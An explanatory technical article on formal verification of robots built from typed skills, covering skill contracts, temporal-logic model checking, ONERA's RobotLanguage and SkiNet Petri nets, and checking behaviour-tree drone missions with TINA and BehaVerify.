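# Verifying robots that act by composing predefined, typed skills

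## What typed skills are and what can be checked before a robot moves

A robot skill is a named capability that a planning program can call, such as driving to a room or picking up an object. Many robots in homes, factories and field work carry out their tasks by calling skills from a fixed library, much as an ordinary program calls library functions. Each skill comes with a declaration of the inputs it takes, the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. A checking program can use these declarations to reject some bad sequences of calls before the robot moves. Testing reveals a fault only after the robot or its simulation has moved. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that an autonomous robot is correct.

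The example here is a household robot with three skills: `goto` drives to a place, `pick` lifts a cup, and `handover` gives the cup to a person. Someone in the home's study has asked for her cup of tea.

### Planner, skills and controllers

*Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (Raïs, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used design with three layers. The decision layer holds the planner, which chooses what to do next. Below it, the executive layer offers skills to the planner and manages each call from request to success, failure or interruption. The functional layer does the low-level work, down to the controllers that move the motors. In *Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024), the executive layer's tasks include breaking an activity into commands, timing them, reacting to outside events and recovering from local failures.

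The layers also describe the world at different levels of detail. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, distinguish the world state, which the planner reasons about, from the execution state, the additional information that the skill code needs. For example, the planner represents the robot as being in the kitchen, while the navigation code needs its x and y coordinates. Many of the failures that occur when a robot executes a checked plan arise from this difference.

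Systems that learn their movements from data are divided in a similar way. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, distinguish three layers: high-level planning, models that turn observations into actions, and control that converts those actions into joint positions, velocities or torques.

### Types and contracts

Sidorenko, Wagner and Ruskowski (2024), in *Skills Composition Framework for Reconfigurable Cyber-Physical Production Modules*, give a compact definition, written for factory machines but general enough for the tea. A skill is a tuple

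S = {C_pre, C_inv, C_post, F}

where the precondition C_pre must hold for the skill to start, the invariant C_inv must hold for as long as it runs, and the postcondition C_post describes the expected state afterwards. F is the function that takes the system from the one to the other. The conditions and declared effects together form the skill's contract. The code or learned policy behind F is the skill body.

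A typed skill also declares the kind of each parameter and result. Sidorenko and colleagues prefer `pick` to take an object rather than a target coordinate and a closing position for the gripper, because a planner can sensibly specify an object but not the other two. The three skills of the tea robot might look like this.

| Call | Kinds | Must hold at the start | Must stay true | Holds afterwards |
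|---|---|---|---|---|
| `goto(p)` | p: place | battery not critical | drive motors on | robot is at p |
| `pick(c)` | c: cup | robot is where c is; gripper empty | base stands still | robot holds c |
| `handover(c, h)` | c: cup; h: person | robot holds c and is where h is | base stands still | h has c; gripper empty |

The table assumes that every fact an action does not list among its effects keeps its value. This is a convention of the standard planning formalism, as described in *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018). If `goto` knocks a cup to the floor on its way, the contract does not list that effect, so the planner's state still has the cup in its original place.

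A governed skill also has an explicit policy on who may call it, within which limits and in which version. For example, the tea robot's owner might allow `handover` only at low arm speed and only to adults. This policy is separate from the skill's contract, which describes what the skill does to the world.

### When one skill can follow another

Konidaris and colleagues treat a condition such as "the robot is at table 13" as the name of a test that the robot can run on its current state, and equally as the name of the set of all states that pass the test. Whether a plan is certain to run then becomes a question about sets. Write E(A) for the set of states in which skill A can end, and I(B) for the set from which skill B can start. B can always follow A if

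E(A) ⊆ I(B).

For a longer plan, the checker works out where the first skill can end and tests whether all of those states lie inside the next skill's start set. It then works out where the next skill can end from those states, and repeats. Suppose `goto(kitchen)` can stop anywhere within 30 cm of a mark on the floor, while `pick` needs the base within 10 cm of that mark. Some endings of `goto` then fall outside the start set of `pick`, so the pair will work only some of the time.

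However, someone has to supply I(B) in advance. Konidaris and colleagues assume that a robot can tell whether a skill can start in its current state, without having a list of every state where it can. This is realistic for a motor controller but doesn't help a checker, which has to evaluate states the robot has not reached.

The condition comes from controller design. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, worked with an arm that bats a ping-pong ball with a paddle. Each controller has a goal and a domain, the set of ball states from which it brings the ball to that goal. One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's domain. Juggling does not prepare palming (keeping the ball at rest on the paddle), because a juggled ball still bounces too high, so they put a catching controller in between. They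 worked backwards from the final goal to assign one active controller to every ball state in the combined domains. In theory, any ball that starts inside those domains must reach the final goal.

On the machine, 49 of 60 carefully introduced balls (82 per cent) were palmed. Five left all the safe domains while crossing a beam that divided the workspace, and six were lost between catching and palming. Burridge and colleagues then added backup controllers whose domains they could not show to be safe, and made the domain for catching more conservative. This version succeeded with 57 of 60 balls, although its proof was weaker. The original derivation was sound, but its model left out noise in the robot and moments when the vision system "hallucinates", as they put it, a ball position that would switch on a different controller. They counted 98 such false switches in the first experiment, nearly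 all harmless because the position estimate settled before the paddle struck.

For learned skills, the same inclusion becomes a training target. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) states it for pairs of learned policies and notes that the set of valid end states can be huge when objects lie about freely. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, pursue it directly for a simulated arm that reaches for, grasps and lifts a cube. They run each trained skill 500 times, save the complete simulator state each time it succeeds, and start the next skill's training from those saved states. This makes the inclusion likely to hold for states resembling the saved ones, but proves nothing about other states.

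Approximate inclusion also becomes less reliable as chains get longer. If every skill met its contract exactly from every state in its start set, checking neighbouring pairs would be enough to verify a chain of any length. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) reports that with learned policies the end states drift slightly at each join, until a later skill starts from a state it cannot handle. Long chains are normal. A fridge-tidying task in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) needs roughly fifteen declared steps, and when its experimenters tested an improved grasp, most runs failed at finding or reaching the object, so the grasp never ran. Even at 95 per cent reliability per step, the robot would reach the fifteenth step in only about half of all attempts.

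### Five plans for one cup of tea

Mira's blue cup and Jonas's white cup are on the kitchen shelf, both holding hot tea. Mira is in the study and has asked for her cup. The robot is at its dock. A short route leads from the kitchen to the study through the hallway, and a longer one goes over the terrace. A plan is any composition of skill calls. It may be a sequence, a program or a behaviour tree (a tree that the robot evaluates repeatedly to decide which skill runs next), but this example only needs sequences.

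The program `goto(kitchen); pick(kitchen); goto(study); handover(blue_cup, Mira)` fails type checking because `pick` requires a cup but is given a place. The checker can reject it using only the declared types of the names, without any information about where things are.

In `goto(kitchen); goto(study); handover(blue_cup, Mira)`, every call is well formed, but the robot has not picked up the cup. The checker starts from the known facts, applies the declared effects call by call, and finds that the third call's precondition, "robot holds the blue cup", is false. This check needs the skills' contracts and a correct starting state.

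Put the missing call back, and `goto(kitchen); pick(blue_cup); goto(study); handover(blue_cup, Mira)` satisfies all the preconditions. The household also has a rule, however: never carry hot liquid past a person. No single skill's contract contains it, because it concerns what happens along the way. A temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes claims about single runs, with G for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment, now or later"; computation tree logic (CTL) can also speak of the different futures that branch off from one state. In LTL the rule might read

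G ¬(carrying_hot ∧ bystander_near).

If the formula used "person" instead of "bystander", it would forbid every handover of hot tea, because a handover brings the cup close to the person who asked for it.

To test the rule, the checker needs an environment model, which describes how the world may respond to the robot. In this example, the model allows Jonas to walk into the hallway at any moment, and we assume that he stays off the terrace. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes model checking as a method that takes a finite-state model and a temporal-logic property, usually goes through every state the model can reach, and returns a counterexample if the property fails. The counterexample here is that the robot lifts the cup and enters the hallway, Jonas comes in, and the robot carries the tea past him.

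Sending the robot over the terrace gives `goto(kitchen); pick(blue_cup); goto(terrace); goto(study); handover(blue_cup, Mira)`. This plan satisfies the types, preconditions and temporal rule. But the blue cup is at the back of the shelf behind a tall jar, and the arm cannot get round the jar from where `goto` stops. The precondition of `pick` mentions only the room, but a few centimetres can determine whether the arm reaches the cup. A checker can detect this geometric failure only if it has shapes, positions and the arm's range of movement.

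The white cup stands at the front. The plan `goto(kitchen); pick(white_cup); goto(terrace); goto(study); handover(white_cup, Mira)` passes every one of these checks but brings Mira the wrong tea. If the planner's goal was "Mira has a cup", a search for any plan that passes the checks will easily find this one. The error is in the translation of "my cup" into a goal, which happened before any checking began.

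The robot can also pick up the wrong cup when the plan correctly names `blue_cup` but the camera software attaches that name to the white one. The contract of `pick` would then be false in the actual kitchen, and the robot may have no way to detect the error. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), the Pick skill ends when the gripper holds an object and is within 15 cm of its resting position. This test uses only the robot's sense of its own joints and gripper, so any cup would satisfy it.

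### What the closed library makes possible, and what the model leaves out

These checks can finish because the library is closed. With five places (dock, kitchen, hallway, terrace, study), two cups and two people, the three skills allow 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 well-typed calls, which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 plans of five calls, few enough for a computer to check. More important, each call has declared effects, so the checker can always compute the states that may come next. It could not do so if the planner inserted a new skill with no contract, or arbitrary motor code. Even with a closed library, the number of states can grow too large to check. Adding a third person who might be in any of the five places multiplies it by up to five, and a realistic home has many such multipliers. This growth is called state-space explosion, and Raïs and colleagues try to limit it by keeping their models small.

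Every verification result depends on the model used. Raïs and colleagues show this with a `goto` skill that cannot start when the battery is critical. Their library has no skill for recharging, so one expects that from some moment on, `goto` never runs, which is written FG ¬Running in LTL. This property fails in a very permissive model of the functional layer, where any permitted event can occur at any time and driving uses no power. It holds in a refined model where driving each metre uses two units of battery.

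Without refining the model, they also prove a weaker claim, FG Critical ⇒ FG ¬Running, which means "if the battery eventually stays critical for good, the skill eventually stops for good". This keeps the model small, but someone then has to justify the assumption that the battery stays critical.

The permissive model allows too much, so it raises a false alarm. A model that allows too little is worse because it can let an unsafe plan pass. If the tea robot's checker had treated `goto(study)` as a single jump from the kitchen to the study, the model would have no state with the robot in the hallway, the rule about hot liquid would hold trivially, and the third plan would pass. A proof about the model also doesn't automatically extend to the program underneath. Raïs and colleagues use tools to generate the executive layer's code from the skill declarations, but a programmer writes the functional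 layer by hand. They leave proving that the abstract models match that handwritten code to future work.

### Where learned parts can enter

The definitions don't require a human author or hand-written code at any particular point. Learned parts can enter at four places, and the damage they can do depends on the place.

The plan may come from a language model instead of a search algorithm. This is the easiest case for a checker, because it examines the calls themselves, regardless of what produced them. Errors can still enter when the request is translated into a goal, as happened with the white cup.

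The contract can also be learned. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022), the robot derives preconditions and effects from recorded data and encodes them in a formal specification. For one block-moving skill, it concludes that a single coordinate of one block determines whether the skill can start. That may be correct, or the data may never have included a situation in which something else mattered. Wertheim and Brafman expect language models to write more of these descriptions from plain text, but would still have a conventional planner choose the actions. A wrong contract is more dangerous than a wrong plan because every later check assumes the contract is correct.

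The system must also determine whether a condition currently holds, such as whether the door is open or the gripper is holding the blue cup. A labelling function does this by mapping robot states and commands to true-or-false statements. It may be a few thresholds on sensor readings or a trained image classifier. Konidaris and colleagues built a robot that learned its own test for an open cupboard door from sensor data. If such a test is wrong, the robot can act on a false description of the room even when the plan and contracts are correct, much as the paddle robot switched controllers based on the wrong ball position.

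A skill's body may be a learned policy, in which case the skill achieves its declared effect only some of the time. Nouri and colleagues trained two navigation skills for a simulated grid of four rooms, one for driving to a target within a room and one for crossing a doorway. They set training to stop at a 95 per cent success rate. They wrote the plans by hand, and movement in the grid is deterministic. On ten layouts not used in training, the chained skills reached the goal in an average of 55.5 per cent of runs.

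## A skill language with built-in checks: the ONERA skillsets

ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, has developed RobotLanguage, a language for declaring a robot's skills and their contracts. ONERA's *Robot Skill Language* describes it. A developer uses RobotLanguage to write a skillset, which contains the robot's skills and the shared state they depend on. ONERA's tools check these declarations and generate much of the executive layer from them. The battery example of Raïs and colleagues is such a skillset.

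### Resources and skills

Conditions in RobotLanguage refer only to resources. A resource is a state machine with a finite list of states, an initial state and a list of allowed transitions. In ONERA's drone example, the battery can be Good, Low or Critical, and it can only move to a lower state. Another resource, `authority`, records whether the pilot, the software or nobody has control. A guard is a logical formula about the current states of resources, and an effect names the state a resource should change to. Events change resources from outside, for example when the pilot takes back control.

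The drone's `takeoff` skill can start only when the software has authority, the drone is on the ground, the motion resource is free and the battery is good. These four resources have 3, 3, 2 and 3 states, so `takeoff` can start in only one of 54 combinations. The invariants are looser, so the battery may fall to Low during the climb, and the skill stops only if the battery reaches Critical. `takeoff` has one successful outcome and two failures, `grounded` and `emergency`, so the planner can distinguish a drone that is still on the ground from one that has an emergency in the air.

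Inputs and outputs have only coarse types. The height for `takeoff` is a floating-point number, so a type check rejects a place name but accepts ten thousand metres. ONERA's listing leaves the upper limit to hand-written code that runs when the call arrives. A guard can't express the limit because resources can't hold numbers, though contract languages that include continuous motion can express it.

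### One call of `go_to`

Pelletier, Lesire and colleagues (2022), in *SkiNet*, wrote a skillset for Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. One resource records whether the motors have power and another whether the robot is under automatic control. A third, `control_mode`, is a lock that can be Idle or Busy. Without its inputs and its failure and interruption clauses, the skill for walking somewhere looks roughly like this:

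```
skill go_to {
  precondition {
    canmove:   lease_status == AutoMode and control_mode == Idle
    ispowered: power_status == PowerOn
  }
  start control_mode -> Busy
  invariant {
    is_auto    { guard lease_status == AutoMode }
    is_powered { guard power_status == PowerOn }
  }
  success is_arrived { effect control_mode -> Idle }
}
```

Suppose a planner calls `go_to` to send Spot to a waypoint while the skill is Ready. The call goes to the skillset manager, the program that ONERA's tools generate from the declarations. The manager first tests the preconditions in the order they are declared. If one is false, the call returns an error and the skill doesn't start. Otherwise, the manager runs the validate hook, C++ code in which the developer can check the inputs, for example whether the waypoint is on the map. It then tests whether all the start effects are possible and, if they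 are, applies them. `control_mode` becomes Busy, and `go_to` is now Running. *Decision-Making and Skill-based architectures for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Albore, 2024) shows the same life cycle with the validate hook before the preconditions, so anyone modelling a particular robot should check which order its manager follows.

The call can end in four ways: the hand-written code reports success, the code reports failure, the planner interrupts the skill, or an invariant becomes false. If an operator takes manual control of Spot halfway through, `lease_status` leaves AutoMode, `is_auto` becomes false and the manager ends the skill at once. The effects of ending it may break an invariant of another running skill, which then ends too. This chain always stops, because a skill that has ended cannot return to Running while the manager is still processing the chain. If an interruption takes time,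 the skill waits in an Interrupting state until the hand-written code reports that it has finished.

RobotLanguage also separates effects from postconditions. The manager applies an effect to its own record of the resources, while a postcondition states what the lower-level code should have brought about, such as the drone being in the air after a successful `takeoff`. When the skill ends, the manager evaluates the postcondition and returns the result, but it can't make the postcondition true.

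### Guards that cannot hold and effects that cannot happen

Before generating code, the tools translate the skillset into constraints for Z3, an SMT solver (a program that checks whether constraints can all be satisfied together). ONERA's *Skillset Verification* explains that each resource becomes a variable whose possible values are its states, and a function specifies which transitions exist. For each guard, the solver looks for one combination of states that makes it true and another that makes it false. A precondition that can never be true permanently blocks its skill, and one that can never be false has no effect. Since the manager evaluates preconditions in order, the solver assumes that all earlier ones hold when it tests a later one. It treats invariants the same way.

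For an effect that moves resource r to state t under guard φ, the solver searches for a combination of resource states x that satisfies

φ(x) ∧ ¬allowed_r(x_r, t).

Here x_r is the current state of r, and allowed_r lists its transitions. Any solution is a case where the guard holds but the effect is impossible. ONERA's examples include the following mistakes.

| Declaration | What the solver finds |
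|---|---|
| One precondition requires resource R to be in state B, the next requires state A | The skill can never start |
| An event's guard accepts both states of a two-state resource | The guard can never be false |
| The pilot may take control from the software, but `authority` has no transition from Software to Pilot | The event's effect fails when the software has control |
| A skill starts in state A, changes R to B and has the invariant R = A | The skill can start and fail in the same instant |

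According to ONERA, a system that fails these checks still runs without crashing and its behaviour remains defined, but it probably won't do what the developer intended. The life cycle has an exit for each case. Contradictory preconditions produce a precondition failure on every call, and an impossible start effect produces a start error. In the third row of the table, a pilot who asks for control receives an error while the software keeps flying the drone, which could then crash.

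Each of these checks examines a small part of the skillset over all combinations of resource states. The solver doesn't determine whether the robot can reach a given combination, so it may warn about a case that never occurs. It also doesn't follow sequences of calls, and the Spot skillset contained an error that appears only in such a sequence.

### Following sequences of calls with a Petri net

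SkiNet translates a skillset into a Petri net so that a model checker can explore sequences of calls. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, connected by arrows. The distribution of tokens over the places, called the marking, represents the current state of the system. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

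SkiNet represents each resource state and each stage of a skill as a place in a net. The start transition of `go_to` takes tokens from AutoMode, PowerOn, Idle and the skill's entry place, and puts tokens into AutoMode, PowerOn, Busy and the skill's running place. It returns the AutoMode and PowerOn tokens because the preconditions only read those resources. SkiNet also gives invariant failures priority over all other transitions, because otherwise another transition could repair a broken invariant before the skill had ended.

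Pelletier and colleagues prove by induction that, for every resource and every skill, the marking m satisfies

Σ m[p] = 1,

where the sum runs over the places p belonging to that resource or skill. This guarantees that a resource is always in exactly one state. They conclude that the net correctly reflects how the skillset would run on the robot, but the induction alone doesn't establish this. A net could satisfy the equation and still contain a transition that the manager never makes. They leave the proof that the net and the running manager behave alike to future work. The validate hook is also missing from the net, so a hook that refuses every call would go unnoticed.

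SkiNet passes the net to existing model checkers, one for LTL and one for CTL and related properties. It first checks for deadlocks, which are markings in which no transition can fire. Spot's net has none, but only because the operator's events can always fire. The operator could keep triggering events while every skill remained blocked. A more useful test is the CTL property

AG EF Running.

The property holds if, from every reachable state, there is some future in which the skill runs. LTL cannot express this because it only describes individual executions.

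This kind of test found the error in Spot's skillset, which is visible in the listing above. When `go_to` succeeds, it sets `control_mode` back to Idle, but its two invariants have no effects. If the motors lost power during a walk, `go_to` ended and `control_mode` stayed Busy, which permanently blocked every skill that required it to be Idle. Pelletier and colleagues fixed the error by adding the effect `control_mode -> Idle` to both invariants. The faulty version would have passed the solver's checks on `go_to`, because each guard can be true or false and each declared effect is possible.

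Generating and checking Spot's net took less than a minute, and no skillset that Pelletier and colleagues tried took longer than a few minutes. However, they call state-space explosion their biggest difficulty. The nets also become too large to debug by eye. A later version, presented in *SkiNet* (Pelletier, Lesire and Godary-Dejean, 2025), translates results back into the skillset's terms, so the developer doesn't have to read the net.

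SkiNet's basic net contains no planner and allows any skill call whose preconditions hold. If a bad state is unreachable in the net, it is therefore unreachable under every plan, including one written by a language model. But the net also includes sequences that no sensible planner would choose, so checking a particular mission, such as a drone's response to a low battery, also requires a model of the plan. In *A formal framework for the specification and verification of robotic skills composition*, Pelletier, Lesire and Godary-Dejean (2025) extend RobotLanguage with patterns for composing skills and generate both the Petri nets and the controller code from the result. They tried this on an industrial inspection mission.

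### A battery that never runs out

The robot in the battery example of Raïs and colleagues has no skill for recharging. Their model of the skill layer is enough to prove that `goto` can be executed, because the proof needs only one run from Ready to Running. Proving that `goto` cannot be executed infinitely often (FG ¬Running) requires more, because the permissive model of the functional layer doesn't connect driving to the battery.

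The permissive model is meant to contain every behaviour of the real functional layer, along with many that the real layer never shows. If it does contain every real behaviour, any property that holds for all the model's runs also holds for the robot. But proving that some run exists in the model doesn't prove that the robot can produce it, because that run may be one of the extra behaviours. "`goto` can be executed" therefore means only that the declarations don't prevent it, and the same proof would hold for a robot with seized motors. A positive result from SkiNet's AG EF test has the same limitation.

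One remedy is the refined model, which tracks the distance driven and the battery level. FG ¬Running holds in this model because driving uses two units of charge per metre and the level cannot fall forever. For example, if the battery starts with 100 units and becomes critical at 20, the robot can drive at most 40 metres before the precondition of `goto` fails permanently.

The robot will eventually stop whatever its exact rate of consumption, as long as it uses at least some fixed amount of power per metre and each run covers at least some fixed distance. The rate would matter for a more practical claim, such as that the robot can always get back to its dock. Refinement also makes the model larger and less general. In the illustration, the checker has to handle 41 battery levels, from 100 down to 20 in steps of two, combined with every possible distance. A different robot may need a new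 model.

*SkiNet-Sim* (2026) takes a similar approach with Petri nets. It builds a model of the functional layer into the guards and effects of the transitions, so that data such as the robot's state can determine which transitions fire. If the robot cannot complete a mission, the tool returns fragments of the model's Python code that may be responsible.

The other remedy is to keep the permissive model and weaken the property to FG Critical ⇒ FG ¬Running. Once the battery is permanently critical, no new call can satisfy the precondition, so `goto` never runs again after any run in progress ends. The formula does not constrain a robot whose battery never becomes critical, such as the one that drives forever in the permissive model.

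To recover the original claim, someone would have to show separately that repeated driving drains the battery:

GF Running ⇒ FG Critical.

GF means "infinitely often". If `goto` ran infinitely often, the battery would eventually stay critical, and the refined property would then force `goto` to stop for good. This contradicts the assumption, so FG ¬Running must hold. An engineer could establish the extra premise with a small model of driving and the battery that leaves out the other skills.

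The battery's declaration can supply part of this premise. In ONERA's drone skillset, no transition leads out of Critical, so once the battery becomes critical, it stays critical. A robot with a charging dock would need such a transition, and its owner would presumably want `goto` to run indefinitely. Raïs and colleagues consider combining the two remedies the most promising option, because it keeps the models general and limits the growth in the number of states.

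### What the generated code leaves to the developer

The skillset manager runs as a node in ROS 2, a widely used framework for connecting robot programs. According to Albore, the generator produces all of the manager's logical behaviour: the resources, guards, effects and events, and the life cycle of each skill. The developer writes the validate hook and the code that carries out the skill between its start and end. If the generator works correctly, the manager checks the declared preconditions on every call and never makes a resource transition that the skillset forbids.

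These guarantees depend on what the hand-written code reports. A skill succeeds or fails only when that code calls the function for that outcome. If Spot's navigation code hangs, `go_to` can stay Running and keep the lock Busy until someone interrupts it. If the code reports success too early, the manager releases the lock and the planner continues as though Spot had arrived.

The resource states can also be wrong. If the battery software never sends the event for a critical level, the manager's record stays at Good while the real battery runs flat. The invariant whose failure should stop the skill still holds in the record, and every check based on that record passes. When an invariant fails, the manager ends the skill and runs the hook for that invariant. Whether the robot physically stops depends on the code the developer connected to that hook.

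In *Skill-Based Architectures in Autonomous Systems*, Malafosse, Albore and colleagues examined 22 projects that used ONERA's toolchain and interviewed 13 people involved in them. Every project had to verify its skillset model, but they found no other common practice for detecting and handling errors. They also found that developers rarely reused skills across different types of robot. For example, a drone and a ground robot can both travel to a waypoint, but the drone's skill also has to deal with altitude and flight status.

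Some proofs would still hold if a learned policy replaced the hand-written motion code. The permissive model lets `goto` succeed or fail at any time, so a safety property proved in it doesn't depend on how the policy moves the robot. It does depend on correct reports of the resource states, and a policy that wrongly reports success can still mislead the planner. Results from the refined model are harder to carry over. That model assumes that the robot uses two units of battery per metre, but a learned policy might spin in place in front of an obstacle, using battery without covering any distance.

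## Behaviour trees over skills: one drone mission checked by two tools

SkiNet needs a model of the plan to check a particular mission. On many robots, that plan is a behaviour tree, whose leaves test conditions or call skills. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, verified a drone's survey mission written as a behaviour tree. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt the same tree for their own tool and found a fault in how the tree handles the battery that Ingrand's proofs had not revealed.

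### Ticks and return values

A tick is one evaluation of the tree, starting from its root. During a tick, each evaluated node returns success, failure or running to its parent. A condition leaf returns only success or failure. An action leaf calls a skill and can also return running, which means the skill has not finished. For example, `goto_waypoint` returns running on every tick while the drone flies to the waypoint.

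The inner nodes decide which leaves run. A sequence runs its children from left to right and returns the first status other than success. If all its children succeed, the sequence succeeds. A fallback (or selector) returns the first status other than failure, and it fails only if all its children fail. A parallel node runs all its children in the same tick and counts how many succeed. A decorator has a single child and changes the child's result. ForceFailure, for instance, turns success into failure.

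These rules leave open what a sequence does on the tick after one of its children returns running. A reactive sequence starts again from its first child, while a sequence with memory resumes at the child that was running. If a sequence tests whether the battery is critical and then flies to the charger, the reactive version repeats the test on every tick of the flight, but the version with memory tests only once, before the flight begins.

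A node called simply a "sequence" has memory in Ingrand's trees but is reactive in PyTrees, the Python library that BehaVerify follows. Copying a tree unchanged from one library to another can therefore add or remove safety checks.

Ingrand found another gap, concerning children that are still running when their parent finishes. For example, a parallel node that needs only one child to succeed may finish when the camera child succeeds, while the drone is still flying. He added two settings to parallel nodes, one to stop the remaining children and one to wait for them to end.

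### A model that also runs the robot

Ingrand's translator, BT2Fiacre, gives each type of node an exact meaning in Fiacre, a formal language for systems with timing. Each node becomes a timed automaton, a state machine whose transitions can have time limits. The automata share a table that records each node's caller and latest status. To tick a child, the parent enters itself as the child's caller. The child does its work, records a status and clears the caller entry, which returns control to the parent. A sequence with memory also has a counter for the next child to run.

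BT2Fiacre generates two versions of this model. TINA, a set of model-checking tools, analyses one offline. An engine called HIPPO executes the other on the robot, replacing the usual behaviour-tree library. Both versions have the same inner nodes. In the offline version, an action such as `takeoff` can return any of the three statuses on any tick. In the executable version, the leaf starts a C or C++ task that commands the drone, and the leaf returns "running" until the task ends. The offline version is therefore permissive, like the battery model of Raïs and colleagues, so a property that TINA proves for all runs of that version also holds on the robot.

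This narrows the gap that SkiNet left between the model and the running program. If BT2Fiacre translates a node wrongly, HIPPO executes the same wrong translation, so the proof still describes what the robot does, although that may not be what the programmer intended. The proof does not cover the C++ code behind the leaves.

To look for translation errors, Ingrand proved properties of the individual node types that Nav2, a widely used navigation system for ROS 2, adds to the standard ones. Nav2's Recovery node has two children, a main action and a recovery action. If the main action fails, the node runs the recovery action and then tries the main action again, up to a set number of retries. For a node allowed one retry, Ingrand used TINA to confirm that the node fails if the recovery action fails, and that a failure of the main action makes the node fail only after the retry has been used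 up. HIPPO then ran the Nav2 trees with simulated robot actions.

### What TINA proved about the drone

The drone takes off and flies a pattern of waypoints at three heights while its camera looks for a target. Before each step of the survey, the tree is supposed to deal with the battery and the drone's estimate of its position. In simplified form, this part of the tree looks like this:

```
ReactiveSequence
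  Sequence (with memory)
    Fallback
      ForceFailure: measure_battery
      battery not critical?
      ForceFailure: land
    battery not critical?
    Fallback
      battery good?
      goto_waypoint(charging station)
  Fallback
    localization_ok?
    ForceFailure: land
  survey
```

ForceFailure makes the first fallback continue after the measurement. If the battery is good, the remaining battery tests succeed and the drone continues the survey. If the battery is low, the drone flies to the charging station. If it is critical, the drone lands, and the forced failure after landing ends the mission.

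TINA checked whether each node can finish, succeed, fail, return running and be stopped by a node above it in the tree, and the results were as Ingrand expected. He then added properties of the mission, and TINA returned "true" for all of them. The drone should try to land if its battery is critical, fly to the charging station if its battery is low, and land if it loses its position. A camera failure should make the whole mission fail, and the drone should never fly higher than six metres.

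Four of these results establish very little. As printed, the formulas for the battery, position and camera have the form

G A ⇒ F B,

which means "if A holds at every moment, B happens at some moment". The intended property is G (A ⇒ F B), or "whenever A holds, B happens then or later". In the first battery formula, A means that the battery is critical and the measurement has just finished. The battery starts out good, so A doesn't hold at every moment, and the printed formula is true whatever the tree does. The other three are true for the same reason. TINA needed 0.001 seconds for each formula, against 242 seconds for the height limit. In its intended form, the camera property would probably be false, because the offline model allows a waypoint flight to return running for ever, and then the mission never ends.

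Ingrand also checked a timed version of the landing property, and this one has the intended meaning. Whenever the measurement finishes with a critical result, the tree calls `land` within two time units, where each visit to a node takes one unit. TINA took 49 seconds to prove this. The height result is sound but modest, because it covers only the heights that the tree commands, which are twice a flight level whose declared range already ends at 3.

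### The cost of exploring every state

The table shows how long TINA took to build the set of reachable states for four of Ingrand's models. A state here includes the timing of the transitions that could come next.

| Model | Reachable states | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover tree | 20,783 | 0.5 seconds |
| Drone tree | 49,196,302 | 76 minutes |
| Nav2 tree | 171,656,098 | 96 minutes |
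| Drone mission in Proskill | 1,545,614,784 | 112 hours |

The rover is a small example from earlier work on behaviour trees. It has to fold its solar panels during storms, and TINA found a state in which a storm hits the unfolded panels. The drone tree has only 38 nodes, but checking it required a server with 256 GB of memory. Ingrand warns that the size of a tree is a poor guide to its number of states. Some very large trees have few states, while a simple tree with many loops and parallel branches can have too many to check.

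The last row comes from Proskill, a skill language for which Ingrand had earlier built the same route through Fiacre, TINA and HIPPO. Its basic skills declare preconditions, invariants and effects, much as ONERA's do. They also declare how long they may take; `takeoff`, for example, may take one to three seconds. Composite skills combine the basic ones with tests, loops and parallel branches.

In Proskill, an outside event can change the drone's battery level at any moment, and a separate monitor skill lands the drone when the level becomes critical. In the tree's offline model, the battery level changes only when the tree's `measure_battery` leaf runs. Proskill's much larger state space presumably comes partly from these outside events, although the two missions also differ in other ways and Ingrand ran them on different machines.

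### One transition per tick

Serbinowska and colleagues reduce the number of states by changing how they encode a tick. BehaVerify reads the tree, a description of its environment and the properties from one file, and translates them for the model checker nuXmv. The first version, described in *BehaVerify* (2022), translated the inner nodes automatically but needed the user's help with customised leaves. The current language also covers how leaves change the tree's variables.

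The example is a drone that wanders over a 20 by 20 grid. On each tick, the tree first tests whether the drone has reached its goal. If it has, a leaf requests a new goal and returns running. Otherwise, another leaf picks one of the four compass directions. Between ticks, the environment moves the drone or places the new goal. A direct encoding in nuXmv uses one step for each node visit and one for each environment update, so two ticks produce a trace of 16 states and 15 transitions. The first tick visits the root, the goal sequence and the test, then returns to the sequence, visits the leaf that requests a new goal, and goes back up to the root.

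BehaVerify's "fastforwarding" encoding keeps only the states at the ends of the ticks, which leaves two transitions:

| State | Drone | Goal | New goal requested | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no | none |
| After tick 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | yes | none |
| After tick 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | no | north |

This works because a tick contains no loops. Each node runs at most once, in an order set by the tree, so BehaVerify can calculate the result of the whole tick in advance. If a leaf adds 1 to a variable x, the encoder writes x + 1 wherever a later node uses the new value, and needs no extra state. If a leaf can choose between four directions, the single transition splits into four. Compilers use the same technique when they give a variable a fresh name after each assignment. The encoding preserves all behaviour at the level of whole ticks, and a property can still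 refer to a variable's value partway through a tick.

Serbinowska and colleagues ran both encodings inside BehaVerify to measure the effect of the encoding alone. They used binary trees of increasing size and a five-minute limit. Times are in seconds.

| Nodes | CTL, fastforwarding | CTL, direct | LTL, fastforwarding | LTL, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.54 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | over 300 |
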